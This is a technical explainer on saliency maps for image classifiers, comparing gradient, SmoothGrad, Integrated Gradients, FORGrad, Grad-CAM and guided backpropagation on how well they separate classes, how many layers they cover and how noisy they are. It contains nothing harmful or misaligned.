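# Class-Discriminatory Saliency Maps and Their Trade-offs: Noise and Incomplete Coverage of Network Layers

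## What it means for a saliency map to separate classes

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, is a heatmap over a machine-learning model's input, usually an image, that scores how much each part mattered to the model's output. An attribution method is a procedure that produces such maps. People use them to debug image classifiers and to check that a classifier relies on the object itself rather than on something that tends to appear beside it. Researchers developed most of the well-known methods between 2013 and 2022 on image networks that are small and old by present standards. Most of the evidence still comes from those networks, most often VGG, GoogleNet and ResNet.

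*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) used a photograph containing a tiger cat and a boxer dog to compare saliency maps for different classes. A classifier gives every class a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities, so a user can request one map for the "tiger cat" logit and another for the "boxer" logit. The first map should highlight the cat and the second the dog. Guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, produced nearly identical maps for the two classes. Grad-CAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, produced distinct maps, but they were too coarse to show the stripes that identify the cat as a tiger cat.

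A saliency method is class-specific if its map changes with the class requested, and class-agnostic if the map stays the same. Papers also call class-specific methods "class-discriminative" or "class-discriminatory". Class sensitivity is a measure of how much the map changes.

### From pixels to logits and back

An image network is a stack of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as input. In a convolutional network, most layers slide small filters across a grid. Each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map, whose cells record how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each place. Filters near the input respond to edges and colours, and filters near the output respond to object parts or whole objects. The final layers usually discard the grid layout and combine all the features into the logits.

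A cell's receptive field is the patch of the image that can influence it, and it grows with depth (distance from the input). After one layer of 3×3 filters, a cell depends on 3×3 pixels, and after two, on 5×5. The grid of cells shrinks with depth because some layers skip positions or merge neighbouring ones. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) computed maps at three depths of GoogleNet, where the grids measure 56, 14 and 7 cells along the shorter side. For an image 224 pixels across, one cell of the last grid corresponds to a block of 32×32 pixels, which is enough detail to tell a cat from the dog next to it but too coarse to show whiskers.

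Between the filters sits a simple unit, the ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If $h_{l-1}$ holds the numbers entering layer $l$ and $W_l$ holds that layer's weights, the layer computes

$$h_l = \max(0,\; W_l h_{l-1}).$$

Many attribution methods then run through the network in reverse. This backward pass starts at one logit and works out, layer by layer, how much a tiny change in each number would change that logit. The answer is the gradient. At a ReLU the gradient goes through if the unit was on for this image and stops if it was off. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the whole trip as a product of matrices. With the ReLU left off the last of $n$ layers, so that logits can be negative, the gradient of the logit $S_c$ for class $c$ with respect to the image $x$ is

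$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} = W_1^{T} M_1 \, W_2^{T} M_2 \cdots W_{n-1}^{T} M_{n-1} \, W_n^{T} e_c .$$

Each $M_l$ is a matrix of ones and zeros that marks which ReLUs were active, and $e_c$ is a vector with a one in the position of class $c$ and zeros elsewhere.

The class appears in that formula only in $e_c$, the rightmost term, and all the other terms are the same for the cat and the dog. Any difference between the two maps therefore begins at the top of the network and must persist through every multiplication down to the pixels.

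### Where the class can drop out

Some methods never use the class. Attention rollout, for example, multiplies together the attention weights of a transformer, a type of network that cuts the image into patches. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that it produces the same map for a given image whatever the class. An edge detector is the extreme case, since it uses neither the class nor the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared one with several saliency methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and found the pictures strikingly similar.

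Other methods take a class as input but return nearly the same map whichever class is chosen. Chefer and colleagues call these "practically class-agnostic". They are the more misleading kind, because a user who enters "dog" gets a plausible map and no warning that "cat" would have produced nearly the same one. The fault is invisible in photographs of a single object. Sixt and colleagues give this as one reason it escaped wide notice for so long, since the standard test collections mostly show one class of object per image.

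The remaining methods are class-specific in practice, and Grad-CAM is the usual example. Even these methods are class-specific only with particular combinations of network and layer. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, found that Grad-CAM separated a model's two top-scoring classes on some networks but not others, and that switching to another layer of the same network could reverse the result. Researchers also disagree about which methods are class-specific in practice. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) judged by eye that their method, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, separated objects better than its rivals did, but Chefer and colleagues list it among the methods that are class-agnostic in practice.

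Maps for two classes also shouldn't always be completely different. Fur raises the cat logit and probably the dog logit too, so a correct map for either class may mark fur on both animals. Williamson and colleagues note that the sets of features supporting different classes can overlap, and that a gradient shows whether a feature supports a class but not whether it supports only that class. The right map also depends on its purpose. Gur, Ali and Wolf (2021), in *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*, distinguish the pixels that affect the classification most from the pixels that the network identifies as belonging to the class. A small patch of stripes might contain all the pixels that affect the classification most, but a map of the pixels belonging to the cat should cover the whole animal.

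### Coverage and noise

Two maps of the same photograph may explain very different amounts of the network. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, make this precise by cutting the network in two:

$$f_{\text{full}} = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}} .$$

The image first goes through $f_{\text{pre}}$. The attribution method treats this step as preprocessing and explains only $f_{\text{explain}}$, which takes the output of $f_{\text{pre}}$ as its input. Coverage is the share of the network's layers in $f_{\text{explain}}$. When a gradient is taken all the way to the pixels, $f_{\text{pre}}$ does nothing and coverage is complete. In standard Grad-CAM, $f_{\text{pre}}$ contains every convolutional layer. VGG19 has 16 convolutional layers followed by 3 other layers, so Grad-CAM covers 3 of its 19 layers.

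A low-coverage map does not show which pixels activated its cells, which is easy to miss once software has stretched the small grid over the photograph. A bright cell over the cat's head means that the cell mattered to the logit, but the cell's receptive field may also include much of the sofa. Finding which pixels activated the cell requires analyzing $f_{\text{pre}}$, which the map does not cover. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) computes maps at intermediate layers, but notes that gradient-based methods usually operate either at the input or at the last convolutional layer.

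Full coverage tends to bring noise, which is fine-grained variation in the map that does not correspond to any visible structure in the image. In a noisy map, bright pixels are scattered over the background as well as the animal. Smilkov and colleagues cautioned that nobody can tell in advance whether this noise is an artifact of the method or reflects how the network classifies, in which case the scattered pixels do affect the classification.

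In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) replaced the top-left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a 10×10 patch of random values and trained a network on the result. The patch carried no information about the class and accuracy barely changed, yet the gradient maps were nonzero on it. They concluded that saliency maps can be untruthful, but added that noise may not always mark irrelevant pixels.

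Calling a noisy map "untruthful" seems a little strong. If the gradient is nonzero on the patch, changing those pixels slightly does change the logit, because the network never learned to ignore them entirely. The map correctly shows which pixels the network is sensitive to, though it is misleading about which ones help it classify. A noisy map may therefore be a correct account of the model, while a clean one, such as an edge detector's output, may have nothing to do with the model.

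### The trade-off

Two December 2020 papers from Tel Aviv University, which share two authors, connected class separation to layer coverage. Chefer and colleagues wrote that the class-specific signal is "often blurred by the salient regions of the image", especially in methods that go all the way to the input, and that some methods avoid this by not going down to the lower layers. Salient regions produce strong activations whichever class is being explained. Many methods weight what they pass backward by the size of the activations. If an image shows a large, sharply lit dog and a half-hidden cat, the dog gains weight at layer after layer, and the map for "cat" increasingly highlights the dog. Gur and colleagues named this effect the saliency bias and presented it as a hypothesis. In their table of nine earlier methods, only Grad-CAM stops short of the input image.

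On this account, one must choose between a map that covers the whole network but has lost much of its class signal and a map that keeps the signal but leaves most layers unexplained. Both papers also mention a workaround, which is to compute a map for the target class and subtract one for the other classes. Both also propose a new method that is supposed to avoid the trade-off entirely, so their authors had some incentive to present it as stark.

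Rao and colleagues describe a similar trade-off but give a different cause. In their account, explaining the last few layers is easier than explaining all of them, and the activations there already represent high-level concepts such as animals, so one would expect a map from those layers to highlight the right region. If this fully explains the trade-off, other methods applied at the same late layer should do about as well as Grad-CAM. But if particular backward rules lose information about the class, the methods should still differ at that layer.

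Methods that cover patches of the image and rerun the classifier need no backward pass, and their maps reflect the whole network. They take a lot of computing time because each map requires many runs.

### How researchers test for class separation

The pointing game, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, uses images in which people have marked the objects. The tester names a class that is present, finds the highest point of the map for that class, and counts a hit if the point falls on a marked object of that class. Accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses, averaged over classes. Because a large object in the middle of the frame makes the game trivial, Zhang and colleagues also score a difficult subset, in which the object fills less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. The score does not measure how much of the object the map covers. It can also be misleading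 when the evidence for a class lies outside the object. Zhang and colleagues show a map for a sink that lands on the tap, because the two so often appear together. If the network does recognise sinks by their taps, the map is correct but scores badly.

Negative perturbation, which needs no outlines, masks pixels from least to most salient and records the classifier's accuracy along the way. A good map keeps accuracy high for longer, which gives a larger area under the curve. Positive perturbation masks the most salient pixels first, so a smaller area is better. Chefer and colleagues mask between 10% and 90% of the pixels and run the test twice, once with maps for the class the model predicted and once with maps for the true class. A class-specific method should do better with the true-class maps, while a class-agnostic one should score about the same in both runs. The runs can differ only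 on images the model misclassifies, since the predicted class is otherwise the true class, so even a real difference in class sensitivity may look small in the final score. Heavily masked images are also unlike the training data, and Sixt and colleagues caution that the model may not behave reliably on them.

The most direct test compares the maps of two logits on one image, but studies differ in which logits they choose. Smilkov and colleagues scale the cat and dog maps to the same range, subtract one from the other and inspect the result by eye. Sixt and colleagues compare the true class with a random one, using a structural similarity index on which identical maps score 1. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) describes a version that compares the highest-scoring class with the lowest. Williamson and colleagues take the two highest-scoring classes and measure what fraction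 of the top 5% of pixels the maps share, counting less than half as a pass. Their test is harder to pass because the top two classes are often similar and share features. All of these tests can detect a method that ignores the class, but passing them doesn't show that a method is good. For example, two maps of random noise would share only about 5% of their top pixels and easily pass Williamson and colleagues' test.

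Randomising the model's weights is a slightly different test, of whether the map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues replace the trained weights with random ones, either all at once, cascading from the output layer down to the input, or one layer at a time, and compare each new map with the original. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be explaining the trained model. The test also bears on class separation because each class has its own set of weights in the last layer. A map that hardly changes when those weights become random is unlikely to change when the user switches from one class to another. The test remains in use, for instance on a vision transformer in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's results depend on the data, and that a method can fail on one task and pass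 on another built so that only one of several objects determines the label.

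## The input gradient: every layer, but a noisy map

The simplest attribution method takes the gradient of one logit with respect to every pixel and displays its size as a heatmap. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed such maps for a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. A colour pixel has three gradient values, one per channel, and they kept the largest absolute value. The method needs one backward pass, which goes through every layer. Their published maps are all for the network's top-scoring class, so they don't show whether the map would change for another class. Each map is also an average over ten cropped and mirrored copies of the photograph, which probably removed some of the noise that later authors complained about.

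### Deriving the gradient

The earlier formula for the gradient follows from how the network computes a logit. For any one image, layer $l$ multiplies its input by the weights $W_l$ and then by the matrix $M_l$ that marks which ReLUs are on:

$$h_l = M_l W_l h_{l-1}.$$

Let $w_c = W_n^T e_c$ be the weights that connect the last hidden layer to the logit of class $c$. Substituting each layer into the next, beginning with the pixels $h_0 = x$, turns the logit into a single product (leaving out additive constants, which do not affect the gradient):

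$$S_c(x) = w_c^T M_{n-1} W_{n-1} \cdots M_1 W_1\, x .$$

As long as no ReLU switches, then, the logit is just a weighted sum of the pixels, and the gradient is the list of weights:

$$g_c = A(x)\, w_c, \qquad A(x) = W_1^T M_1 \cdots W_{n-1}^T M_{n-1}.$$

Since $A(x)$ is the same for every class, the cat and dog maps differ by $A(x)(w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}})$. They look alike if $A(x)$ shrinks the difference between the two weight vectors to almost nothing.

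A network with two pixels, two hidden units and two classes can show this. Let the first hidden unit compute $x_1 - x_2$ and the second $x_1 + x_2$, and let $w_{\text{cat}} = (2, 1)$ and $w_{\text{dog}} = (-1, 1)$. For the image $(2, 1)$, the hidden units receive 1 and 3, so both are on. The cat gradient is $(3, -1)$ and the dog gradient is $(0, 2)$, so the maps clearly differ. For the image $(1, 2)$, the first unit receives $-1$ and switches off. The only active unit raises both logits equally, so both gradients are $(1, 1)$ and the maps are identical.

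The same example shows that the map can change abruptly. The cat gradient jumps from $(3, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$ when the first pixel becomes darker than the second. A real network has many such switches, and a slight change to the photograph can flip a lot of them.

### Why the map is noisy

Differentiation amplifies fine detail. Take the function

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x).$$

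On a plot $f$ looks like a straight line, because the ripple moves the output by only 0.01. But its slope swings between $-9$ and $11$, so the slope at a single point doesn't reveal the overall trend, which has a slope of 1. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) prove more generally that taking a gradient multiplies each component of a function by its frequency, and so acts as a high-pass filter. This alone is enough to make gradient maps scattered if the network's output contains small, fast ripples.

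Frequency here refers to how fast the output changes as a pixel gets brighter, whereas noise in a map is variation from one pixel to its neighbour. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, connect the two. Their first theorem states that for data such as photographs, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, the amount of high-frequency content in the network's function carries over to the amount of high-frequency content across the gradient map. The sharp corner of the ReLU is one source of it. To test this they replaced the ReLU with a rounded version,

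$$\tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right),$$

which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. They trained otherwise identical networks on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet, at two resolutions), with ten random starts each. In every setting, sharper corners produced maps with a higher average spatial frequency.

Pooling layers also add noise. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each block of cells, so the backward pass sends the whole gradient to the cell that held that value and zero to the others. If a gradient of 4 arrives at a 2×2 block, max-pooling returns one 4 and three zeros, while average-pooling returns four 1s. Striding, in which a filter skips positions, also distributes the gradient unevenly. A 3×3 filter that moves two cells at a time covers some cells once and others two or four times, so the backward pass produces a checkerboard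 pattern.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much high-frequency content ends up in saliency maps. They took the Fourier transform of maps for 1,000 images, averaged the strength at each spatial frequency, and fitted a line to the result. A flatter line means more fine detail. Gradient-based methods produced more high-frequency content than methods that mask the image and rerun the network, and Grad-CAM fell in between. When they followed the gradient down through a ResNet-50, the high-frequency share jumped at each max-pooling step. It also jumped in an untrained ResNet-50, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling largely changed the pattern. A VGG16 gave similar results. The result from the untrained network matters most here, because its maps cannot reflect anything learned about cats or dogs.

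Kim and colleagues, whose random-patch experiment showed gradient maps highlighting a meaningless corner, attribute the noise to irrelevant features that the network fails to filter out in the forward pass. The gradient at a pixel can be nonzero only if at least one ReLU above it is on in every layer, so if background features keep switching ReLUs on, the background will appear in the map. Kim and colleagues outlined the objects in 100 CIFAR-10 images, then blanked out activations inside the network on either the object or the background and measured the margin between the correct logit and the highest other logit. Blanking the object reduced this margin much more. Yet the filters seemed to respond to the background about as readily as to objects, although this was a judgement by eye. In a larger network, they also saw weak background gradients grow as they propagated toward the pixels, and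 designed a method, RectGrad, to cut off these gradients at each layer.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, proposed a cause that depends on depth. They built untrained networks that turn one number into another, with 200 ReLUs per hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers the gradients resembled white noise, in which one value reveals nothing about the next. They proved that in a plain, fully connected network the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs, $L$ layers below the output, is

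$$\frac{1}{2^L}.$$

The proof counts active paths through the network. Each of two typical inputs activates half the units in a layer, and a quarter of the layer's units are active for both, so at each layer only half of the paths active for one input are also active for the other. After ten layers, the correlation between their gradients is about 0.001. ResNets add each block's input to its output, and with normalised activations the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers, to about 0.1 after 100 layers.

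This theorem covers only networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. Two nearly identical photographs also share far more than a quarter of their active units. When Mehrpanah and colleagues varied the depth of trained networks, the amount of fine detail in the gradient hardly changed. Shattering is therefore the weakest of these explanations for noisy saliency maps in trained classifiers. The evidence for ReLU corners and max-pooling is better because researchers changed each suspected cause and the noise changed with it.

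### SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients as averages

If the slope at one point is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to average it over many points. SmoothGrad does so over $K$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat g_c(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

With many samples, this gives a slope of $1 + 10\,e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}\cos(1000x)$ for the rippled line above. The swing in the slope falls from 10 to about 6 at $\sigma = 0.001$ and to about 0.1 at $\sigma = 0.003$, where the slope is close to the trend's slope of 1.

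The difficulty is choosing $\sigma$, since nobody knows in advance which ripples are unimportant. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that adding noise is always a low-pass filter. Combined with the gradient, which favours high frequencies, it keeps a band in the middle. For a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients, they find that the band has the shape

$$\|\omega\|^2 e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\|\omega\|^2},$$

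where $\omega$ is the frequency. Doubling $\sigma$ halves the frequency at which the band peaks. Two people who choose different values are looking at different parts of the network's behaviour, and Mehrpanah and colleagues show that their maps can contradict each other. They suggest either picking the $\sigma$ whose band best matches the classifier's own spectrum or averaging over many values of $\sigma$.

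Integrated Gradients averages along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, to the real image, and multiplies the result by the distance travelled. For pixel $j$, with $T$ steps,

$$\text{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_j}\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{T}(x - x')\right).$$

With enough steps, the values add up to the image's logit minus the baseline's logit. For the rippled line, the value is exactly $f(x) - f(0)$, to which the ripple contributes at most 0.01.

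The method was designed to address saturation, a different fault of the raw gradient. Suppose a logit rises with a pixel's brightness up to 1 and then stays flat. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is zero, although the pixel has raised the logit by 1. The average slope between 0 and 2 is one half, and multiplying it by 2 recovers the full contribution. Because of this multiplication, a black pixel always scores zero when the baseline is black. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that the signs of the scores can flip with the length of the path, so a negative value does not necessarily mean that the pixel counted against the class.

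With both kinds of averaging, the class still enters only through $w_c$. SmoothGrad replaces $A(x)$ with its average over noisy images. Integrated Gradients averages $A$ along the path and multiplies the result by $x - x'$, which is the same for every class. Averaging can reveal a difference between the cat and dog maps that was hidden by noise. SmoothGrad can also create a difference that is absent from the photograph's own gradients. In the two-pixel network, the cat and dog gradients at the image $(1, 2)$ are both $(1, 1)$, but added noise sometimes makes the first pixel brighter than the second and switches the first unit on, so the averaged maps differ.

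How much it helps depends on the task. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, tested these methods on five tasks where the correct region to highlight is known. Four use 8×8 images in which a four-pixel shape determines the class. The fifth uses rendered 3D scenes, which a ResNet-18 classifies by whether metal or rubber objects dominate. The scores below measure the overlap between the highlighted region and the correct one, where 1 is perfect. The table omits one 8×8 task, on which no method scored above 0.01.

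| Task | Random map | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape in a fixed place, added to the background | 0.059 | 0.201 | 0.181 | 0.218 |
| Shape in a fixed place, multiplied with the background | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.165 | 0.048 |
| Shape moved and rotated | 0.061 | 0.225 | 0.242 | 0.540 |
| Rendered scenes | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.179 | 0.109 |

Integrated Gradients scores far higher than the other methods on the moving shape but worse than a random map on two of the other tasks shown. Katakam's method multiplies the gradient by a weight for each pixel position, based on the gradient's size there across the training set. It reaches 0.314 on the first task but only 0.233 when the shape moves, about the same as the plain gradient. The weight is the same for every image and class, so it suppresses noise without helping to tell classes apart. All of these maps explain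 the predicted class, and most come from a network with 234 parameters, so the comparison provides little evidence about class separation in large photographs.

### Filtering the gradient

To reduce the noise, Muzellec and colleagues developed FORGrad, which removes all spatial frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient. The user can then apply any preferred attribution method to the filtered gradient. FORGrad adds almost no computing time.

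They first tested whether the high frequencies removed by the filter carry information. A gradient should predict how the output changes when the image changes slightly, so they compared the prediction errors of filtered and unfiltered gradients. The two errors were nearly the same, and both were much smaller than those of a gradient made of zeros, random noise or shuffled values. They concluded that the high frequencies are uninformative.

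Muzellec and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs on 1,280 ImageNet images and kept the one with the highest faithfulness score. This score is based on how quickly the class probability rises when pixels are inserted into a blank image, from most to least salient, and how quickly it falls when they are deleted in the same order. On 1,280 other images with a ResNet-50, filtering raised the score from 0.18 to 0.28 for the plain gradient, from 0.24 to 0.31 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. It lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.35 for VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean. Grad-CAM scored 0.31. RISE, which masks random parts of the image and reruns the network, scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, while the filtered gradient took less than one second.

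These gains are large for such a simple change, though a little less surprising given that the cut-off was the one that maximised the same score on different images. A second measure, the correlation between a pixel set's total salience and the drop in the output when those pixels are removed, barely changed (0.40 to 0.39 for the plain gradient). Muzellec and colleagues argue, however, that this measure favours high-frequency maps.

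Filtering also removes much of the fine detail that made the input gradient attractive. In one of their examples, the best cut-off is 10 cycles per image, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide the smallest blobs are about 11 pixels across. A single Grad-CAM cell is 16 or 32 pixels across, depending on the network. The filtered map still covers every layer, but it no longer shows details as fine as whiskers.

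The filter treats the maps for every class alike, so the difference between the filtered cat and dog gradients is the filtered difference between the originals. The class signal therefore survives only if it lies in the low frequencies. None of the reported scores tests this. Muzellec and colleagues did repeat the weight-randomisation test after filtering, and methods that had failed it before still failed.

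### What smoothing costs

Mehrpanah and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of the same fine detail. In their account a smoothed map is the exact gradient of a different, smoother function $\tilde f$, which stands in for the network $f$. They define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the two gradients, summed over the data:

$$\mathcal G(f, \tilde f) = \int_{x \in \mathcal X} \left\| \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x) \right\|_2^2 dx .$$

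The raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition. For other methods, the stand-in function is usually unknown, so the gap is estimated from the change in the map's average spatial frequency. For a convolutional network trained on Imagenette, the raw gradient had an average frequency of 0.390 (in units of one ten-thousandth). SmoothGrad lowered this to 0.286, a gap of 0.104, and Grad-CAM lowered it to 0.293, a gap of 0.097. Integrated Gradients hardly changed it. On this measure, making the map clearer also makes it less faithful.

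Their alternative is to smooth the network itself. With rounded ReLUs, the raw gradient had an average frequency of 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad achieved on the ordinary network, and its gap was still zero. However, this method requires training a new network, and rounded networks learn more slowly. It also doesn't help explain a classifier already in use.

The estimate of the gap is crude because it compares only average frequencies. Two maps that highlight entirely different objects can have a gap of zero, and the gradient for "dog" would probably be rated a nearly perfect substitute for the gradient for "cat". The estimate therefore cannot detect the loss of class information.

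So one group finds that removing fine detail makes maps more faithful, while another counts the same removal as a loss of faithfulness. They are measuring different things, and the rippled line shows how both can be right. At a point where the line's slope is 11, that slope correctly predicts the effect of changing $x$ by 0.0001. For a change of 0.1, the correct slope is about 1, which smoothing recovers. Smooth maps score better on tests that insert or delete whole pixels because those are large changes. A researcher studying adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes that fool a classifier without visibly altering the image, would want the raw gradient. Someone asking whether the network used the dog's head is usually interested in a larger change, so the filtered map seems the better choice.

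Both groups found smaller effects on vision transformers. SmoothGrad's gap was 0.017 on a ResNet-50 and 0.001 on a transformer, and FORGrad's improvements were less striking on transformers. Much of what researchers know about gradient noise may apply only to convolutional networks.

### Whether the map depends on the class

Gur and colleagues write that gradient-based methods can produce class-specific maps at deep layers but "fail to do so for the input image", which fits Chefer and colleagues' conclusion about SmoothGrad. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because $A(x)w_{\text{cat}}$ and $A(x)w_{\text{dog}}$ are equal only if $A(x)$ erases the whole difference between the two weight vectors. In practice, it matters how large the remaining difference is and whether it is related to where the cat and the dog are.

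Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, measured how much the maps depend on the class. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, they computed maps for the classes that a VGG16 ranked most and least likely, and correlated the two. In one photograph, the most likely class was a corgi and the least likely a black widow spider. Since the photograph contains no spider, the spider map should be uninformative and the correlation close to zero. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* repeated the test on two other photograph collections, PASCAL VOC and COCO, with a VGG16 and a ResNet-50.

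| Method | Rebuffi and colleagues | *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | close to 1 | 0.99 |
| Excitation backpropagation | close to 1 | not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | not reported | 0.516 |
| Gradient | negative when summed over channels | 0.461 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | closest to 0 | 0.226 |
| Grad-CAM | negative | 0.013 |
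| Occlusion (masks one square at a time) | not reported | −0.099 |
| RISE | not reported | −0.239 |

Guided backpropagation fails to discriminate between classes in both studies. In the repeat study, the gradient is clearly not class-agnostic, but it is much less class-discriminative than Grad-CAM. Rebuffi and colleagues report a negative result for the gradient, which seems to contradict this, but the difference may be due to how each study combined the three colour channels into one number.

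Suppose the tiny network from earlier keeps $w_{\text{cat}} = (2, 1)$ but the dog has the opposite weights, $(-2, -1)$. For the image $(2, 1)$, the gradients are $(3, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$, which have a correlation of $-1$. If we take absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did, both maps become $(3, 1)$ and the correlation is 1. The same gradients therefore look perfectly opposed or perfectly class-agnostic depending on whether the map keeps their signs. Rebuffi and colleagues explain their negative scores similarly, saying that the network has learned that evidence for its top class is evidence against its bottom one.

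A strongly negative score therefore doesn't show that the two maps mark different places, since the spider map may mark the same corgi face as the corgi map with the sign reversed. Rebuffi and colleagues treat zero as the ideal, while *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* accepts any score at or below zero.

Noise makes low positive scores hard to interpret as well. Suppose two maps consist of an identical pattern, which ignores the class completely, plus unrelated noise. Their correlation is

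$$\frac{V_{\text{pattern}}}{V_{\text{pattern}} + V_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $V$ stands for variance. If the noise is as strong as the pattern, the correlation is 0.5. The gradient's 0.461 is what one would expect from maps with no useful class information and noise about 1.2 times as strong as the pattern. It is equally what one would expect from fairly clean maps that partly separate the classes. The gradient was also the least stable of the seven methods in that study when the image changed slightly, with a score of 0.168 against 0.013 for Grad-CAM, which makes the first reading more plausible.

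An experiment by Rebuffi and colleagues shows that extra randomness lowers the score. Before computing a map, they adjusted the network's weights by one small training step toward the class in question. This weakened the correlation for nearly every method, and they present it as a way to increase class sensitivity. In their examples, though, the step made the map for the least likely class look more random. That is reasonable for a class that isn't in the picture, but it doesn't make the map better at distinguishing a cat from the dog beside it.

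The test is also easy, because the least likely class is almost never present in the image. The same is true of the random classes that Sixt and colleagues used. In the pointing game, which uses only classes that are present, *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* reports 54% for the gradient and 75% for Grad-CAM. Rebuffi and colleagues got better results by computing the gradient at whichever layer of a ResNet-50 worked best. On the difficult subset, where the object is small and another class is present, it hit 70.3% of the time, against 42.4% for always pointing at the centre. The gradient therefore carries class information at some depth, but a map drawn at an intermediate layer doesn't cover the layers before it, and covering every layer was the reason for using the input gradient.

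Two additions would make the correlation test more informative. The first is a baseline correlation between two cat maps for the same photograph, computed before and after an invisible change to the pixels. If that is also around 0.46, the cat and dog maps differ by no more than the noise. The second is to filter the cat and dog maps before comparing them, as FORGrad does. If the correlation then rises toward 1, the maps differed only in fine detail. If it stays low, the gradient highlights different parts of the image for each class.

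## Guided backpropagation: a clean map that ignores the class

SmoothGrad and FORGrad clean up the gradient by averaging or blurring it. Guided backpropagation instead changes the backward pass, and its maps cover every layer while staying sharp enough to show whiskers. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) traces the method to DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2013. Springenberg and colleagues combined DeconvNet with the ordinary gradient a year later to produce guided backpropagation. Grün and colleagues found it the sharpest of the methods they compared. Across four networks, they noticed that the more accurate ones had more focused maps, which seemed to help explain why some networks classify better than others.

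### Three rules for the ReLU

The ordinary gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation differ only at the ReLUs. Let $z$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, and let $R$ be the signal that reaches it from above on the backward pass. The three methods pass on

$$\text{gradient: } \mathbb 1[z>0]\,R, \qquad \text{DeconvNet: } \mathbb 1[R>0]\,R, \qquad \text{guided: } \mathbb 1[z>0]\,\mathbb 1[R>0]\,R,$$

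where $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The gradient drops signals at units that were off. DeconvNet drops negative signals, and guided backpropagation drops both.

This example uses a patch of two pixels with values $(2, 1)$ and a layer of four units, each with its own filter. The table shows the signals propagated back from the cat logit.

| Unit | Filter | ReLU input $z$ | Signal $R$ for "cat" | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided |
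|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map is the sum of the surviving signals, each multiplied by its filter. For the dog, let the four signals be −1, 2, −1 and 2.

| | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat map | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
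| Dog map | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |

The gradient marks the first pixel for the cat and the second for the dog. DeconvNet's cat map includes unit 3, which was off and had no effect on the logit. Guided backpropagation marks both pixels for both classes, and its cat map is identical to the patch.

The exact match is a coincidence, because unit 1's filter happens to equal the patch, but some resemblance is expected. A unit is on only if its filter has a positive dot product with the patch, so the filter partly resembles the patch. Guided backpropagation adds such filters and never subtracts one, so the sum also partly resembles the patch, whichever class is chosen.

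### Why the image comes back

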